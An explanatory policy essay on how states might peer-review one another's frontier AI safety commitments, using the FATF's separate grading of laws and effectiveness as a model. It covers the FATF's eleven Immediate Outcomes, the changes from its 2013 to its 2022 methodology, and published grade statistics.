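# Grading results separately from rules in international peer review of AI safety

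## What countries have promised on AI safety and what peer review could check

Peer review between states checks whether governments keep their agreements. Experts from several countries assess another country's performance against a standard that all the countries accept, and usually publish what they find. Governments use it in fields such as money laundering, aviation safety and public health, where no world authority can compel a state to act. Since 2023, governments and companies have also made a series of international commitments about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. States might be able to review one another on these commitments too.

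A state can pass every law it promised, open a testing institute and appoint a regulator, and still have unsafe models reach the public as often as before. Reviewers who looked only at its laws would give it full marks. They would also have to look at results, such as how often unsafe models reach the public, but it is unclear whether anyone could measure these well enough to grade them.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, probably has the longest record of trying to grade results separately from rules. The G7 founded it in 1989. Through a network of regional bodies, about 205 jurisdictions have committed to follow its 40 Recommendations and to undergo reviews, called mutual evaluations. Each review produces two separate sets of grades. The technical compliance grades show whether the required laws,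 powers and institutions exist, and the effectiveness grades show how far the country achieves eleven defined results. Reviews used to focus mainly on laws, but effectiveness is now the main component because, according to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, experience had shown that "having the laws in the books is not enough". The country has to prove to its assessors that its measures work.

### From inputs to impact

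Evaluators of public programmes commonly split a policy into four stages. Inputs are the resources and powers available, such as money, staff and statutes. Outputs are what an authority does or produces with them, such as inspections, fines and model evaluations. Outcomes are the changes in the world that the outputs should bring about, and impact is the final good the policy exists to achieve.

A hypothetical state wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Its inputs are a law that gives a testing institute access to new models before release, and the institute's forty specialists and their computers. Its outputs are the tests. In one year the institute tests twelve models, finds five whose refusals a persistent user can overcome, and writes to the five developers. The outcome depends on how the developers respond. If they repair the models or hold them back, fewer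 models with a known weakness in their safeguards reach the public. If they release the models on schedule without repairs, nothing has changed, even though the inputs and outputs are the same. The impact would be fewer attacks and fewer deaths.

Impact is a poor basis for a grade, even though it is what people care about. Biological attacks are so rare that ten years without one would be little evidence that the institute's work was effective, and if one did happen, the attacker might have used a model from another country. Outcomes also have more than one cause (a developer may have repaired the model because its own staff found the flaw), but releases happen often enough to count.

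Outputs are the easiest to count, but a count of tests is useful only if the tests detect what they are meant to detect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, cites a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A change in the wording of a test prompt can shift the result considerably. The review also reports the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A reviewer would therefore need to interpret even the count of five flawed models in the example, because a second institute with weaker tests would have found only two, and the industry it supervises would have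 seemed safer.

### The commitments as of December 2026

Five sets of commitments supply most of what a reviewer could work from at present.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | To what | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and withhold any model whose risks they cannot keep below them | No reviewing body; outsiders can read the frameworks |
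| Hiroshima reporting framework (G7 and OECD, February 2025) | Companies that choose to report | Answer common questions about how they apply the G7 code of conduct | The OECD publishes the answers and does not grade them |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it, by treaty | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Each state reports periodically to a conference of the parties |
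| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models (2024) | Companies that place such models on the EU market, by law | Document the models; for the most powerful, also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | States and companies that signed, voluntarily | Build a common framework for evaluating models, share information on incidents, disclose known risks | No review of signatories |

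The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding promise of the five, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stay above a threshold. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. But each company sets its own thresholds, so an outsider can check a company against its own document but has no common standard for comparing two companies.

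The Hiroshima framework grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023 for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that compares national policies, collects and publishes companies' reports on their own practices. These reports show some of what developers do, but even a full and truthful description of a testing procedure may not show whether testing ever stopped a release.

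Of the five, only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty, and it comes nearest to peer review because states report to one another within two years of joining and at intervals afterwards. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The treaty covers public authorities and those acting on their behalf, but it excludes national security and gives each state some choice in how to address risks from other private companies. It is not mainly about frontier AI, so a state could perhaps file a conscientious report that says very little about the most capable models. The range of peers is also narrow. Eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations, and none was from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*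 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

The EU AI Act is legally binding. Its heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act defines as those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission, not the 27 national governments, supervises these models. This is awkward for a review built around states, because assessors visiting a member state would also have to go to Brussels to examine how frontier models are supervised.

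The Paris Call is the newest of the five, and its membership is still changing. Six states and ten companies signed on the first day, 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A copy from the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the firm Sakana AI. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gave the total as 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The Dutch copy, unlike the Canadian one, lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the text appoints no one to verify that signatories keep their commitments. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it also sets no shared risk limits and that the United States,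 China, Google and Meta had not signed.

Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, asked for more than this in September 2026. In a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they urge UN members to consider founding a global body that could write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once a model passes an agreed level of capability. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

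The contents Guterres proposed appear in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). They include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models. That last item concerns models. Whether anyone would also evaluate governments is a separate matter, which the list leaves open, and the negotiators would have to settle it. (Proposals for an AI body on the pattern of the FATF do exist, and a later section takes them up.)

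### Promises by states and promises by companies

Most of the specific promises in these documents come from companies, so a review of states cannot grade them directly. The Paris Call shows why, because some of its commitments apply to only one group. Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Assessors could check directly whether these channels exist, whether anyone has used them, and what happened to those who did. Developers commit to maintain mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Assessors of a state have no standing to test these mechanisms inside a company, but they can ask whether the national authority knows if they work, how it found out, and what it did if they did not.

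Peer reviewers would grade a state's AI oversight regime, meaning its laws, authorities, testing bodies and enforcement practice for frontier AI taken together. The FATF similarly grades countries, even though banks carry out the checks on customers.

Under this indirect approach, a state that supervises nobody deserves little credit even if a careful company there keeps every promise. If a company elsewhere breaks its word and the regulator catches the breach early and forces a repair, that counts in the regulator's favour, even though the model was unsafe. An agreement purely among companies gives a review of states nothing to assess unless a public authority undertakes to supervise it. In September 2026 President Trump brought together top executives who signed an agreement of roughly this sort, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described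 as "focused mainly on self-regulation".

Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but neither government signed the Paris Call, although the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Most of the states that signed are what Schwab and colleagues call middle powers. Such a state must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". A fair review would have to judge it by what it can control, such as the conditions it sets for selling a model on its territory or for buying one for its own hospitals and ministries. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed one such condition in a video message to the Barbados summit, which allAfrica also reported. He suggested making agreement to the Paris principles a requirement for access to markets. If a government adopted this idea, reviewers would at least have one of its own decisions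 to examine.

### How far anyone assesses states already

Researchers have begun to compare what countries do about frontier AI. Two comparisons from the second half of 2026 cover many countries, and both focus on inputs rather than results.

Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and recorded provisions on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, so a review that checked only which topics were covered would be fairly favorable. Yet only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings, like the invented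 institute described earlier, which could not require a reply to its five letters. This suggests that in many countries the step from output to outcome depends on developers' goodwill. The study covers only provisions, however, so it does not show how developers respond to these bodies in practice, and a developer may well fix a fault without being ordered to.

The other comparison, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), used public information to assess the readiness of 24 countries on 22 indicators. It warns against treating the result as a judgment or ranking of any country. Readiness here means the arrangements a country has made, so the assessment is far more like the FATF's technical compliance grade than its effectiveness grade. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on technical evaluation, verification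 and accountability.

It found that fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Reviewers grading results would need records of incidents and near misses to judge whether oversight prevents harm, and in most of these countries they would have to find the evidence some other way.

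## How the FATF grades effectiveness

Reviewers cannot count incidents that nobody recorded. The FATF handles such gaps by requiring the assessed country to show that its measures work. If it cannot, the assessors must conclude that the measures do not work. A country that keeps no records therefore gets a poor grade, which gives it a reason to start keeping them.

This rule comes from the Methodology, a manual for assessors that the FATF (2022) adopted in February 2022 and began to use in 2024, for its fifth round of evaluations. The FATF has amended the manual several times, most recently in October 2026 (FATF, *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*). It has kept the two sets of grades throughout. The FATF's regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use the same manual when they assess a country.

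### Grading the laws

The FATF breaks each of its 40 Recommendations into numbered criteria, and assessors check a country's rules against them one at a time. Recommendation 27, on the powers of financial supervisors, has four. Supervisors must have the authority to monitor financial firms and make them comply, to inspect them, to compel them to hand over information, and to penalise those that break the rules, if necessary by withdrawing a licence. Assessors look for the statute or regulation that confers each power, and then grade the Recommendation as a whole:

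- Compliant: there are no shortcomings.
- Largely compliant: there are only minor shortcomings.
- Partially compliant: there are moderate shortcomings.
- Non-compliant: there are major shortcomings.

Assessors can also mark a Recommendation "not applicable" if a country's structure or legal system leaves it nothing to apply to.

Assessors choose a grade by considering how many criteria the country fails and how much each one matters there, without using a formula. A gap in the rules for casinos matters much more in a country whose economy depends on gambling than in one with three small casinos. So even the grades for laws involve some judgment, although two lawyers who read the same statute would probably agree on most of these grades.

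### The eleven outcomes

The reviewers grade effectiveness by judging how far the laws and institutions produce the outcomes the FATF expects, without using the criteria.

The outcomes form a hierarchy with three levels. The top level is one High-Level Objective, to protect the financial system and the wider economy from money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Three Intermediate Outcomes support it. First, the country's policy and its cooperation at home and abroad should reduce the risks. Second, banks and other businesses should keep criminal money out, or detect and report it. Third, the authorities should disrupt the criminals and terrorists who still get through, punish them and take their money. The lowest level has eleven Immediate Outcomes, which are specific enough for assessors to examine one by one.

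| No. | Immediate Outcome, in plain words | Intermediate Outcome it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country understands its risks, and its authorities coordinate their action against them | Policy and cooperation |
| 2 | The country exchanges useful information and evidence with other countries and helps them act against criminals and their assets | Policy and cooperation |
| 3 | Supervisors oversee banks, other financial firms and crypto firms according to risk, and these firms check their customers and report suspicious transactions | Prevention |
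| 4 | The same holds for exposed businesses outside finance, such as casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants | Prevention |
| 5 | Criminals cannot hide behind companies and trusts, and the authorities can find out who really owns them | Prevention |
| 6 | The authorities use financial intelligence, such as reports of suspicious transactions, in their investigations | Detection and punishment |
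| 7 | The authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, and courts punish it with penalties that deter | Detection and punishment |
| 8 | The authorities trace criminal property and permanently take it away | Detection and punishment |
| 9 | The authorities investigate and prosecute the financing of terrorism, and courts punish it with penalties that deter | Detection and punishment |
| 10 | Terrorists and their backers cannot raise, move or use money, including through charities | Detection and punishment |
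| 11 | People and organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use money, in line with UN sanctions | Detection and punishment |

Assessors grade only the eleven Immediate Outcomes. They may discuss the Intermediate Outcomes and the High-Level Objective in general terms in their report, but they don't grade them or give the country an overall mark.

In the four-stage scheme of inputs, outputs, outcomes and impact, the High-Level Objective is the impact. Launderers hide what they do, so nobody knows with much confidence how much criminal money passes through a country in a year, and a grade for protecting the economy would be mostly guesswork. The FATF avoids this by grading one level further down, where authorities and firms leave records of what they have done. (Whether all eleven are really outcomes is disputed, and a later section examines the objections.)

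### How assessors judge a single outcome

The Methodology contains four kinds of material for each Immediate Outcome. Immediate Outcome 3, on the supervision of financial and crypto firms, is a convenient example because supervision is also an AI regulator's job.

The description of each outcome begins with the "characteristics of an effective system", a short account of success that assessors use as their benchmark. Under Immediate Outcome 3, effective supervisors keep criminals from owning or running financial firms. They find breaches quickly, have them corrected and impose penalties where necessary, and the firms' compliance improves over time. The firms understand how criminals might use them, check who their customers are and report suspicious activity.

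The core issues are the questions that assessors must answer to decide how close the country comes to this benchmark. Several concern the supervisors. Assessors judge how well licensing keeps criminals out, how well supervisors understand which sectors and firms carry the most risk, and whether this understanding determines whom they inspect and how thoroughly. They also judge whether the supervisors' penalties deter and whether supervisors can show that their work has changed how firms behave. Other core issues concern the firms' own conduct, such as whether they turn away customers whose identity they cannot establish.

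To help with the answers, the FATF gives examples of information a country might supply. These include the number and size of firms in each sector, the supervisors' manuals and risk models, the frequency and scope of inspections, the breaches inspectors found, and cases in which a penalty led a firm to improve. The FATF also lists specific factors for assessors to consider, which mostly concern the arrangements behind a result, such as whether the supervisor has enough staff for the size and riskiness of the industry it oversees.

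Only the core issues are compulsory. A country can offer evidence other than the listed examples, and it does not fail because one of them is missing. If assessors treated the examples as a checklist, the effectiveness assessment would become another test of whether certain things exist, which the technical grades already cover.

With the core issues answered, the assessors choose one of four grades.

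| Grade | How far the country achieves the outcome | Improvements it needs |
|---|---|---|
| High effectiveness | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Substantial effectiveness | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Moderate effectiveness | To some extent | Major |
| Low effectiveness | Not at all, or to a negligible extent | Fundamental |

A grade of "moderate effectiveness" is worse than it sounds, because it means the country needs major improvements. A country that needs only "moderate improvements" gets the higher grade of substantial effectiveness.

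The grade describes how much a country still has to do, not how active it is. A financial centre that inspects hundreds of banks can get a lower grade than a small farming country that inspects ten, if the financial centre's largest risks are still uncontrolled. As with the technical grades, there is no formula. The FATF does not fix how many core issues a country must satisfy to reach "substantial", and the core issues can carry different weights in different countries.

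The two sets of grades are separate but related. Supervisors can hardly supervise a firm well without the legal power to inspect it, so a country with very poor laws will seldom be effective. The FATF allows for exceptions, for example where risks are low or the country has compensated with other measures. The link between good laws and effectiveness is much weaker, because a country can have all the powers on the FATF's list and not use them.

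### Evidence, risk and excuses

The country being evaluated bears the burden of proof for both sets of grades. This is easy for laws, since the government can hand over the text. For results, it has to assemble case files, inspection reports and statistics, and explain what they show. This is practical because the government holds the records, and a small team of visitors could not find them alone.

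The rule also has a drawback, because a country that does good work but documents it badly can get the same grade as one that does little. This could matter a good deal for AI, where a testing institute may have examined a model under a confidentiality agreement with its developer. If the government cannot show the results to foreign assessors, it would get no credit under a strict application of the rule. States that wanted a review of this kind would probably need to agree beforehand on how assessors could see confidential test results.

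The FATF also insists that assessors interpret statistics in light of the country's circumstances and alongside other evidence, rather than treat grading effectiveness as a statistical exercise. Suppose one country convicts 200 people of money laundering in a year, nearly all of them small-time thieves who spent what they stole. Another convicts 15 people who ran the networks that moved most of its drug money. Ranking the countries by convictions would wrongly put the first one ahead. The same problem would arise if an AI institute reported how many models it had tested without saying which ones.

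Every evaluation starts with the country's risks, because assessors need to understand them before they can interpret such figures. They look at the crimes that generate money there, the terrorist groups that raise funds, the flow of criminal assets across its borders and unregulated financial business. They begin with the country's own risk assessment, but the FATF warns them not to accept it uncritically. If they find it unreasonable, they try to reach a common view with the authorities. If that fails, they explain the disagreement in the published report and rely on their own understanding for the rest of the evaluation. Otherwise, a government could improve its grades by understating its worst problem.

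The assessors then weight each part of the financial, crypto and non-financial sectors as "highly important", "moderately important" or "less important". They consider each part's size, products and clients, how much of its business crosses borders, how far people rely on cash, and the size of the informal economy. They include the weights and their reasons in the report, so readers can see why a failure in one sector lowered a grade when a failure in another did not.

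Risk thus affects what assessors expect from a country, but weak institutions do not lower that expectation. The FATF recognises that an effective system normally needs political stability, the rule of law, capable and independent courts, and honest, accountable institutions. Where these are missing, assessors should name their absence as a possible cause of poor results. But assessors grade all countries against one standard, and an unfavourable context "should not be an excuse for poor or uneven implementation".

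The grades make no allowance for a country's poverty, which may seem harsh. The argument for this is that criminals can use a badly defended financial system whatever the reason for its weakness, and a more lenient grade would mislead the foreign banks and governments that read it. The FATF does make some allowance when it chooses countries for its public lists. In its procedures for the fifth round, the FATF (2022) revised how it makes that choice, to concentrate on the countries that most endanger the international financial system and to support those with little capacity.

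For AI, the same approach would weight a state's duties by its exposure. A country with no frontier developer but many hospitals that use AI would have to show good control over what the hospitals buy, and assessors would spend little time on its supervision of training runs. If its regulator had only three specialists, assessors could report this as the cause of a low grade but could not raise the grade to compensate.

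### An evaluation from scoping to follow-up

A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. The FATF schedules countries based on the time since their last evaluation, their level of risk, and the relative size of their economy and financial sector, so large financial centres with old reports come early in the round.

The assessors are national experts, such as supervisors, prosecutors and financial investigators, whom the FATF has trained. They may come from FATF members, members of its regional bodies or observer organisations. The FATF President appoints the team, considering the languages and legal knowledge the evaluation requires, and the assessed country has no say. The country's officials receive separate training on what they must provide and prove.

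Under the fifth-round procedures, the FATF first gathers views from outside the country on its risks and how well it cooperates internationally. This helps with Immediate Outcome 2 in particular, because partners know how long the country took to answer their requests. In the scoping exercise that follows, the assessors study the threats, the structure of the economy, the types of financial business and the maturity of the country's system, and decide which areas to concentrate on.

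The assessors then review the country's laws, mainly on paper. This takes about four months, or longer if they need translations or further documents, and produces a draft with grades for all 40 Recommendations. Meanwhile the country sends its first evidence on effectiveness. The assessors read this before travelling so that they can spend the meetings on doubtful points.

The on-site visit is mostly about effectiveness. Assessors question supervisors, police and prosecutors. They also question banks and other private firms, whose accounts can confirm or contradict what officials say. If a supervisor describes its inspections as demanding and several banks recall a short, friendly inspection, the assessors have to find out who is right. The country can supply more information during the visit and afterwards.

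The team then writes a draft report with proposed grades, along with a draft Roadmap of Key Recommended Actions, which lists the most important things the country has to fix. A second draft follows. The country comments in writing and meets the assessors face to face, and independent reviewers check the quality of the work and its consistency with other reports. But the assessors decide what text and proposed grades go forward.

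The assessors present the report to the FATF's plenary, a meeting of all its members held three times a year. The members can change a finding or a grade only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote. This protects the assessors well, because any member who agrees with them can block a country's attempt to get a better grade. The rule also protects a lenient draft, because lowering a grade requires the same consensus.

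The June 2026 plenary adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye, according to the FATF (2026). The FATF evaluated Canada jointly with the Asia/Pacific Group, one of its regional bodies. Publication was due in September or October, after a further review for quality and consistency that was open to countries across the whole network.

The plenary adopts the Roadmap together with the report. The Roadmap gives the country three years to deal with its deficiencies. If it does not, it automatically faces measures that can include a public statement of concern from the FATF. Countries with the most serious deficiencies may go onto a public list. A later section discusses the drawbacks of listing.

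This timetable would be slow for frontier AI. Over 18 months, developers are likely to replace the models that the assessors examined at the start, so a report would have to focus more on how well the authorities keep up with new models than on their record with particular ones.

### What changed between the 2013 and 2022 methods

The FATF first gave effectiveness its own set of grades in its 2013 Methodology. The 2022 version keeps the eleven outcomes and the four grades but redefines two of the outcomes, which affects comparisons over time.

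In the 2013 version, Immediate Outcome 3 covered supervisors and Immediate Outcome 4 covered the firms they supervise. Each applied to all regulated businesses, including banks, crypto firms, casinos and lawyers. The 2022 version divides the outcomes by industry instead. Immediate Outcome 3 now covers financial and crypto firms and their supervisors, and Immediate Outcome 4 covers regulated businesses outside finance and their supervisors. The FATF said in an April 2022 summary that separate grades would give a clearer picture of each area and lead to more precise recommendations.

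The new arrangement is more informative when a country supervises its banks well and its estate agents badly. The old method would have given that country a middling grade for supervision, and readers could not have told from it where the problem was. But the new arrangement combines the supervisor's work and the banks' own checks in a single grade, so readers can't tell from it when banks do their checks carefully although their supervisor is weak. To find out whether the supervisor makes a difference, they have to read the text of the report.

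States designing an AI review would have to choose between the same two arrangements. If they want to judge governments, there is a good case for the older one, which graded authorities and companies separately. Otherwise a state could get a good grade because a careful developer happened to be based there.

According to the same FATF summary, assessors should now concentrate on a country's greatest risks, even if investigations and convictions are easier to get elsewhere. The change suggests that some countries had presented easy successes as evidence of effectiveness. Recommendations to countries are also meant to be more concrete, with specific actions and dates. The round lasts six years, whereas earlier ones took ten on average, so readers should less often have to rely on a decade-old report.

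Both methods are now in use. The regional bodies move to the new one only after they finish their previous round, and the 2013 rules still apply to countries in that round. The plenary adopted the first fifth-round reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). It adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026 (FATF, 2026), and those on Canada and Türkiye in June. Most published grades therefore still come from the 2013 method, and old and new grades for Immediate Outcome 3 measure different things.

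### An invented example: good law, wrong inspections

A hypothetical country has 30 small savings banks with local customers, four large international banks, and 50 crypto firms that exchange and hold digital currencies, mostly for clients abroad. The crypto firms move about as much money across the border each year as the four large banks do.

The country's law on supervision is sound. One authority licenses and supervises all 84 firms, and it can inspect them, demand any document, impose fines and withdraw licences. Its written procedures require it to inspect riskier firms more often and more thoroughly. The assessors' only criticism is that the maximum fine for a crypto firm is too low to deter the largest ones.

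The country does very well on technical compliance. It is compliant with Recommendation 27, on supervisors' powers, because it meets all four criteria. Recommendation 26, on the supervision of financial firms, requires inspections to follow risk, and the country is compliant because its procedures include that requirement. It is largely compliant with Recommendation 15, on crypto firms, because the low fine is a minor shortcoming.

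For Immediate Outcome 3, the assessors ask what the authority did with its powers. In three years it made 240 inspections, a large number for its size. Of these, 228 were at savings banks, 12 were at the large banks and none were at crypto firms. The officials say that savings banks are familiar and cooperative, and that no one on the staff knows much about crypto. They also say they phone the crypto firms regularly, but they have no notes of the calls.

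The assessors weight the large banks and the crypto firms as highly important and the savings banks as less important. They then consider the core issues.

Licensing works fairly well. The authority checked the owners of all 84 firms and refused two crypto applicants with criminal records. Its understanding of risk is poor, since its own risk model puts crypto firms in the top category but the authority doesn't use the model to plan inspections. Its work at the savings banks has had an effect, because breaches fell from an average of nine per visit in the first year to two in the third. At the large banks, inspectors found serious faults and made sure the banks corrected them. The authority can't show any effect at the crypto firms, because the telephone calls don't count as evidence without records.

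The assessors also look at the firms. Savings banks and large banks know their customers and sent in 6,000 reports of suspicious transactions over the three years, while the crypto firms sent 20. When the assessors interview staff at six of the crypto firms, those at four cannot explain how they establish who a client is, so the low number of reports is weak evidence that the clients are honest.

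The most defensible grade is moderate effectiveness. The country achieves the outcome to some extent, through its licensing and its work with the banks, but it needs major improvements because half of its highly important business is practically unsupervised. Substantial effectiveness would be too generous because the lack of crypto supervision is more than a moderate fault. A strict team might argue for low effectiveness, but it would have to treat the results at the large banks as negligible. The method depends on judgment here, so two competent teams might disagree.

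If the authority doubled its inspections of savings banks to 456, its grade would stay the same, although its annual report would look much better. If the country had three tiny crypto firms instead of 50 large ones, the assessors would give the sector less weight, and the same record could be rated as substantially effective. If the authority moved 30 of its savings-bank inspections to the crypto firms and could show that those firms then began to check their clients properly, the grade might rise without any additional inspections.

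An AI testing institute could make the same mistake. It might test dozens of small models whose developers welcome the attention, but never test the two powerful models that most people in the country use. Assessors could not detect this from the institute's legal mandate or its total number of tests. They would need a list of the models in use, some idea of the danger each one poses, and evidence of what happened to each after testing.

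In the invented country, the Roadmap would probably prioritize the crypto firms. A Key Recommended Action might require the authority to hire or train specialists, inspect the ten riskiest crypto firms within 18 months, and follow up each serious breach until the firm corrects it. After the three years, the FATF would want to see the inspection reports and evidence that the firms had changed their practice. Because the country already had a good law, passing a new one would not be enough.

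## What the published grades show

Countries with good laws and poor results, like the invented one above, are common. In an April 2022 stocktake, the FATF (2022) added up the grades of the 120 jurisdictions, out of 205, that had completed an evaluation since 2013. It found that 76% of technical compliance grades were satisfactory (compliant or largely compliant), compared with 21% of effectiveness grades (high or substantial).

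The FATF describes the 76% as a share of countries, but both figures seem to be the average share of grades that were satisfactory. The stocktake gives the percentage of jurisdictions that were effective on each of the eleven outcomes. Those percentages average about 44% for FATF members and 15% for other jurisdictions, within two points of the FATF's overall figure for each group. On average, a jurisdiction therefore had about 30 satisfactory technical grades out of 40, but only two satisfactory effectiveness grades out of eleven.

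Some of the 40 Recommendations are easy to meet. Nearly every country, for example, keeps its bank secrecy laws from obstructing the rules. So it is fairer to compare rules and results within one area at a time.

| Area | Jurisdictions with satisfactory rules | Jurisdictions with effective results |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding risk and coordinating action | 75% | 82% of FATF members, 19% of others |
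| International cooperation | 82% to 91%, depending on the Recommendation | About half |
| Supervision | 68% for financial firms, 42% for other businesses | 10% |
| Prevention by banks and other businesses | 81% for rules on checking customers | 3% |
| Company ownership | 52% | 9% |
| Investigation, prosecution and confiscation | Nearly 85% | 28% for use of financial intelligence, 9% for prosecution, 19% for confiscation |

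Almost 90% of the jurisdictions had given their supervisors adequate powers. The FATF read 59 of the evaluation reports to see in more detail how supervisors used them. Only 17% of financial supervisors, and 3% of those covering other businesses, largely matched their supervision to the risks. In 59% of cases, the penalties supervisors imposed had limited effect or none.

The table also shows a much wider gap between FATF members and other jurisdictions in effectiveness grades than in technical grades. For technical grades, 85% of members' were satisfactory, compared with 73% of the others'. For effectiveness grades, the figures were 43% and 14%. One reason may be that many non-members started late. More than half of the countries in the sample, most of them non-members, had never assessed their money-laundering risks before this round, and nearly two-thirds finished an assessment in the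 year before the assessors arrived, which left them little time to act on the findings.

### How much of the gap comes from timing

The stocktake compares grades from different dates. It uses the latest available technical grades, which the FATF and its regional bodies update as countries amend their laws, but all its effectiveness grades come from the original evaluations. If a country passed a new law two years after its evaluation, the law could count in the 76%, but if its supervisor began inspecting the right firms that same year, the change would not count in the 21%.

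Australia shows how much this can matter. FATF's *4th Round Ratings* (2025) gives it 24 satisfactory technical grades out of 40 in April 2015 and 30 in March 2024, but the same effectiveness grades on both dates, with five out of eleven satisfactory. The changes in technical grades alone widened the gap between the two satisfactory shares from 15 percentage points at the evaluation to 30 points nine years later. Australia may have become more effective in those years too, but nobody re-graded its effectiveness.

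The stocktake gives before-and-after figures for two Recommendations across all 120 jurisdictions. Satisfactory grades for Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, rose from 51% to 75% through follow-up alone. For Recommendation 29, on the units that analyse reports of suspicious transactions, they rose from 79% to 91%. If all 40 Recommendations had risen by as much as Recommendation 1, the technical figure at the time of the original evaluations would have been about 52%. The true figure was probably higher, because many countries were assessing their risks for the first time and had more than usual to fix. Even 52% is well over twice the 21% for effectiveness, so timing probably explains less than half of the gap.

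A stricter pass mark for effectiveness is unlikely to explain the rest. Judging by the wording, the effectiveness test is more lenient, because a law with "moderate" faults fails while an outcome with "moderate" faults can still pass. But the two scales have no common unit, so the difference between 76% and 21% does not measure how far practice lags behind law.

The FATF also reports that technical compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because evaluations under the present 40 Recommendations began only in 2013, so the 2012 figure must rest on an older standard. In the previous round, assessors used the 2003 Recommendations and the 2001 special recommendations on terrorist financing. The two rounds also covered different groups of countries, with 176 jurisdictions in the earlier round and 120 in the later one.

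Some of the old requirements were narrower, so the real improvement could be larger than 40 points, but follow-up re-grading inflates the later figure. Recommendation 29 is easier to compare because the FATF gives the original grades for both rounds. The share graded satisfactory rose from 45% to 79%, and follow-up added another 12 points. Laws improved a great deal, although the exact size of the overall rise is uncertain.

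### The first fifth-round results

Each fifth-round report contains both sets of grades, which avoids the problem of different dates. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings 2022 methodology* (2026), updated in May, covers seven countries. The FATF (2026) visited the United States in March and published its evaluation on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article by a blogger who writes about offshore finance, summarises the American grades.

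| Country | Satisfactory technical grades (of 40) | Satisfactory effectiveness grades (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| United States | 30 | 9 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

The eight countries have satisfactory grades on 91% of the Recommendations and 59% of the outcomes. This gap is smaller than in 2022 but still clear. Most of the eight are FATF members, and 43% of members' effectiveness grades in the stocktake were satisfactory, so the 59% is weak evidence about the world as a whole.

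Technical grades would have been a poor guide to effectiveness in this group. Austria and Latvia each have 39 satisfactory technical grades, but Latvia is effective on ten outcomes and Austria on three. Malaysia has no unsatisfactory technical grades and falls short on five outcomes. The United States has the weakest laws of the eight by this count and the second-best results. Across all eight countries, the correlation between the two counts is about zero. It rises to about 0.4 without the United States, so a single country can change the correlation substantially in a group this small.

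Austria was also effective on three outcomes in its previous evaluation, in 2016, when its laws were already good. Although the total stayed the same, some individual grades changed. Austria rose from moderate to high on company ownership and from low to moderate on both financial intelligence and prosecution, but fell from substantial to moderate on international cooperation.

Seven of the eight countries are effective on supervision (Immediate Outcome 3), compared with 10% of jurisdictions in 2022. Much of this apparent progress may come from a change in how countries are graded. The 2022 method moved businesses outside finance, the weakest sectors, into Immediate Outcome 4, which only Singapore passed.

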